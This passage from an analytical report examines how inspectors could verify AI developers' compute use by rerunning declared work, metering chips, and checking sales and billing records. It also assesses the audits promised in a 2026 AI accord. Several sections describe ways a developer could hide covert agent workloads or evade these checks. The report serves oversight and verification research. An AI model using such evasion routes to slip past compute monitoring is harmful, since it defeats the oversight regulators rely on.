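For even half of the alarms to be real, the inspector would have to use a threshold that missed about nine diversions in ten. These results depend on the assumed rate of diversion. If one check in ten involved a diversion, 56% of alarms would be real at the original threshold. An inspector with other grounds for suspicion, such as a whistleblower's report, could therefore give an alarm much more weight.

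After an alarm, the inspector needs records from another source, because repeating the calculation with the same sales figures would reproduce the same errors. A developer could also misreport its sales or traffic, but its figures would then not match its customers' payment records and its cloud suppliers' invoices.

A few companies hold a large part of those records. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The filing doesn't name them, but an inspector who obtained their payment records could check about a quarter of the company's sales. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, uses OpenAI's leaked accounts to calculate that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. An inspector could therefore check most of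 what OpenAI says it spent on serving against Microsoft's invoices.

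## Proposed AI agreements: what commercial records could add to compute accounting

Inspectors under an international agreement might have much better evidence than sales figures, because they could use compute accounting, which compares a developer's declared work with its measured use of compute. Scher and Thiergart, who mainly want to rule out large training runs, describe how this could work when a government may be trying to cheat with the help of its own companies. Baker and colleagues address the same situation and also cover the use of finished models.

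### Checking declared work by repeating it

The developer first declares what its chips did. For a training run, Scher and Thiergart propose a registry containing the data, the settings, the random seed and the checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). For inference, the equivalent would be a log of requests and the model's answers.

The inspector then chooses entries at random and runs them again. For training, the inspector starts from one checkpoint and tests whether the declared code and data lead to the next. For inference, the inspector gives the same model the same prompts and compares the answers. A small sample can test a very long log. If one logged request in 100 were invented, a random sample of 300 would include at least one invented request 95% of the time.

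A developer won't want to hand its models and data to a foreign inspector, so the repeat runs would take place in a small data centre that both sides have secured. Ideally, the inspector would learn only whether the declaration was correct.

Running the same request twice can produce different answers. Models choose some of their words at random, and chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. In some models, the answer to one request can also depend on which other requests are in the same batch. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove these differences by recording the random seeds, repeating whole batches and using whole-number arithmetic.

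The developer would also have to keep its users' prompts for a while. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing prompts costs about 0.01% as much as processing them with a large model. But storing them creates a privacy problem, and some AI companies let customers opt out of having their data kept. The agreement could allow developers to delete logs after a few days, or let large customers store their own.

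A dishonest developer might declare more work than it did, to account for chip time it used for something else. It could claim to have run one job several times, or submit code with calculations that its chips never carried out. The inspector could search for duplicate jobs and examine the code for unnecessary steps, though Baker and colleagues expect these steps to be harder to catch than the duplicates.

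### From declared operations to chip-hours

The comparison itself is a subtraction:

unexplained compute = measured compute − compute that verified declarations explain

Both amounts must be in the same unit, and converting declared work into chip time requires assuming how efficiently the chips ran. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s using 8-bit arithmetic. At its theoretical maximum, an H100 performs 7.1 × 10^18 of these operations an hour, but real training runs are slower. Baker and colleagues list three options for dealing with this difference.

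Option A counts chip-hours, for example with an electricity meter on each server, and assumes that the developer ran its declared work efficiently. Baker and colleagues write that training already commonly reaches about 50% of the theoretical maximum. At that rate, the run would take:

10^25 ÷ (7.1 × 10^18 × 50%) = 2.8 million chip-hours

The inspector should assume a high efficiency, because a low one lets a dishonest developer hide work. If the inspector assumed 25% and the chips really reached 50%, the declaration would account for 5.6 million chip-hours, half of which the developer could use in secret. However, assuming 50% is unfair to an honest developer whose chips reached only 40%, because that developer would have used 3.5 million chip-hours and be unable to account for 700,000 of them. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best efficiency achievable in practice and offering technical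 help to developers who fall short of it.

Option B estimates the number of operations the chips performed, mainly from their power draw. The estimate can exceed the declared number even if the developer is honest, because chips often discard an intermediate result during training to save memory and calculate it again later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a run of 10^25 operations, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25.

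An inspector who made no allowance for repeated work would be unable to explain a third of the measured operations. But if the inspector allowed 50% more operations for every run, a developer that repeated nothing could hide 5 × 10^24 operations. A model like Kimi K2.6 needs 64 billion operations per token, not counting attention, so it could process about 78 trillion tokens with the hidden operations. DeepSeek's service would have taken about 100 days to process that many tokens at the rate it published for a single day.

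Option B therefore assumes that chips repeat little or no work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cap how much work developers repeat, although this would make training less efficient. Inference doesn't normally repeat work in this way, so option B suits it better than training. Its main weakness is the conversion from power to operations, which Kimpson and colleagues found an operator can manipulate.

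An inspector can't use options A and B together on training, because A assumes the fastest way of running the job, which often includes repeating some work, while B assumes the chips repeat almost none.

Option C compares the physical pattern of a job, such as its power draw and data traffic over time, with the pattern expected from the declared work. Only chip-hours with a matching pattern count as explained. The inspector could learn the expected pattern by running the job on similar chips. The inspector then doesn't have to estimate efficiency, but the method assumes that the developer can't finish the job in fewer chip-hours while producing the same pattern. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a developer could do this.

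A developer with several kinds of chip has another way to hide work. In Baker and colleagues' example, one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. By giving each server the job it does best, the developer completes 200 units of each. It could declare only 100 of each, claiming to have assigned the jobs the other way round, and keep half its output secret. To guard against this, the inspector would have to assume that the developer gave each server the job it does best. This could matter at Anthropic, which uses four makes of chip.

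### What sales records add

The commercial check uses records that developers already keep, so it needs no meters or shared data centre. However, it tests only the part of a fleet used for serving, and it is far less exact than compute accounting.

Once the inspector has a token count, the commercial check uses much the same calculation as option A, and both depend on an assumption about how fast the chips work. Applying LMSYS's benchmark to DeepSeek's traffic left more than a third of the serving chips unexplained. Option A would have produced the same gap with that benchmark, even if the inspector had repeated a sample of requests and confirmed the token count, because better evidence about tokens doesn't correct a wrong assumption about chip speed.

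However, sales records can expose a false log that rerunning the prompts would miss. Suppose a developer runs covert agents and logs their prompts as customer requests. If the inspector reruns those prompts, the answers will match the log, because the model did produce them. Comparing the log with customers' bills would reveal requests that nobody had paid for, unless the developer attributed them to free users or its own staff.

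Payment records could also close a gap in one of Baker and colleagues' privacy proposals. They suggest that customers who own little data could vouch for it instead of storing it for inspection. The inspector would check the identities of a few to confirm that they were small users. A developer might invent thousands of small customers to hide its agents, but giving each of them a believable payment history would be harder.

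Bills would also complement a method that Scher and Thiergart favour, dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between them. Such a group can't take part in a large training run, but it can still run covert agents.

Neither report appears to propose comparing a developer's revenue or token sales with its chips. The closest ideas in Baker and colleagues' report are two of its 15 supplementary methods, which they consider either too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on alone. One is a financial audit that checks whether an organisation's cash flows add up, and the other is a "sanity check" on whether its claimed activities make sense. For example, they would be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Checking whether the inference a developer claims to run fits its sales would be a numerical version of this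 sanity check.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could track purchases of chips and other data-centre components to find hidden projects, or use private financial data to judge how much a country earns from AI. Tracking purchases might reveal undeclared chips, and data on earnings might reveal powerful models, but neither would show how known chips were being used. The anomalies in inference cost that *Signals in the Noise* discusses come closer to showing this.

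Baker and colleagues argue for counting compute rather than other resources that AI developers use, such as data, electricity and skilled staff, because high-end AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space. An inspector can therefore track them without examining much unrelated activity. Money isn't on their list, and it lacks both advantages because it pays for everything a company does and can move without leaving a physical trace.

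### The records worth asking for

Four kinds of record would make the commercial check much more useful. The table ranks them by how much each would improve the estimate and whether anyone other than the developer could confirm it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it could reveal to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens by model, split into input and output | The developer; cloud companies for models they host; customers for their own use | Which models sell, and what customers use them for |
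| Realised price by model | The developer; customers and cloud companies hold the bills | Discounts for large customers, and profit on each model |
| Chip-hours by workload | The developer; cloud suppliers know how many chips it rented | Research priorities, serving costs and perhaps the date of the next model |
| Free and internal tokens | The developer | The cost of free users, and how far agents have taken over its own work |

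Token counts come first because they replace the estimate based on price, which varied fivefold for a single Anthropic model. They would be even more useful if they separated cached from fresh input and came with typical request lengths.

The realised price is mainly useful for checking the token counts, since tokens multiplied by price should equal each model's revenue. Customers' bills can confirm the price.

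Chip-hours by workload would be the most direct evidence if the inspector could trust them. They rank third because they are the claim being tested, and Anthropic, for example, doesn't disclose how it divides the cost of shared chips between serving and research. They are more useful with token counts. If a developer's records implied 1,000 tokens per second per chip, and the same model handled 5,000 per chip in a test with similar requests, the inspector would have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

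Free and internal tokens rank last only because hardly anyone outside the company can confirm them. They would rank higher if the inspector could sample the server logs, because unpaid use can take up most of a developer's serving compute, as it presumably does at DeepSeek.

Developers would be reluctant to give these records to a foreign government, and domestic competitors would also like to see them. Baker and colleagues propose that tests on models and code should reveal as little as possible, perhaps only whether the developer complied. The same approach could work for sales records. A computer that both sides trust would compare the records with the fleet and report only whether the unexplained remainder exceeded an agreed limit. This would keep prices and token counts secret, but an honest developer that exceeded the limit wouldn't know which figure had caused the problem.

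Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing cryptographic hashes to check that a developer makes the same claims in different places. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. If a developer deposited a hash of its token records every month, an inspector could detect whether it had rewritten March's records in June, after learning which chips the inspector was asking about. The hash wouldn't show whether the original records were true.

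### How far the audits promised in 2026 reach

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (also called SpaceXAI), according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

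The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits. First, each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment. Finally, a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

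None of the four layers mentions revenue, token counts or chip use. The outside auditor's task, as quoted in The Western Journal, is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that by testing models and reading safety procedures, without seeing billing records.

A thorough auditor might still need one of the four records. The companies promised to monitor their models during deployment, so the auditor could ask whether the monitoring covers everything that runs, including internal agents. The auditor would check this by comparing the jobs the company monitored with a complete list of jobs from its chips. That list is close to a record of chip-hours by workload, and it could expose covert agents more directly than sales figures could. But the accord doesn't require this comparison. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out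 that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so one company's auditor might ask for the job list while another's didn't.

Under the quoted terms, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The terms mention no government or foreign inspector. The board might well act on a report that a few employees had diverted the chips, but if the company's leaders or the government had ordered the work, an outside inspector might never hear of it.

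The companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Business Standard. At these meetings, they could agree on a common format for usage records, which would make the records easier to audit. The accord also acknowledges that turning its steps into law may make sense, and a law could require companies to give these records to a regulator.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Their value for this check depends on what the companies let them see. An evaluator who can test a new model but can't open the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, would learn little about how the company uses its fleet. The auditing provisions of Illinois's SB 315 would likewise help only if they gave auditors usage and billing records as well as safety documents.

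### A cheap screen or a distraction?

The main argument for the commercial check is that an inspector could start using it almost immediately. A few analysts could request a developer's token records and bills this quarter. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Precise measurement might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a method for repeating samples of declared work would take one to five years to develop, though they had low confidence in most of their estimates.

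The results could also help inspectors decide where to use more intensive methods. If one developer's sales accounted for a much smaller share of its declared serving compute than another's, the inspector could rerun a larger sample of its requests or interview more of its staff. Baker and colleagues suggest increasing random sampling wherever a finding is ambiguous.

Falsifying sales records would also involve more people. A developer that invented customers would need bank accounts and payments for them, and finance staff who kept quiet. Baker and colleagues point out that documents are harder to forge when employees can report violations safely. They also argue that evading a weak check may expose a cheater to a stronger one. In their example, a country hides a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but has to hire one of the few companies that have done such work, whose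 employees might talk.

However, the check is too coarse to catch the violations that matter in these proposals. Baker and colleagues want to detect undeclared uses of thousands of chips. In the hypothetical fleet of 1.19 million H100e, even an inspector who had counted the chips and knew how much compute went to research could raise the alarm only if about 52,000 H100e, or 4.4% of the fleet, were unaccounted for.

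Direct measurement isn't always more exact. The lowest limit on hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues reached was 5.9% of a machine's capacity for declared work, which looks slightly worse than that 4.4%. But the 5.9% limit holds even if a developer is determined to cheat, whereas the 4.4% offers no protection if the developer declares its agents as research.

A government-run project could escape the check because it may have no customers, as with a military laboratory. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to play a major part in future AI development. Even if the developer is commercial, the government might order banks, cloud companies and auditors to support a false account. Foreign customers' records would be harder to control, but they cover only part of the sales. The check is therefore better suited to a national regulator supervising private companies than to an agreement between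 rival governments.

The check could also do harm if it replaced data centre inspections. A government that didn't want inspectors might offer sales records instead, and the other side might accept them because they cost less and cause fewer disputes. A developer whose records matched its declared inference compute would then appear to have passed an inspection, although nobody had examined the chips it uses for research. Meanwhile, honest developers with many free users could spend months answering questions about gaps in their records.

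An agreement could reduce this risk by using the commercial check only to add inspections. If a large remainder were unexplained, inspectors would ask more questions and repeat a larger sample of the work. They would still count the chips, read the meters and choose jobs at random if the remainder were small.
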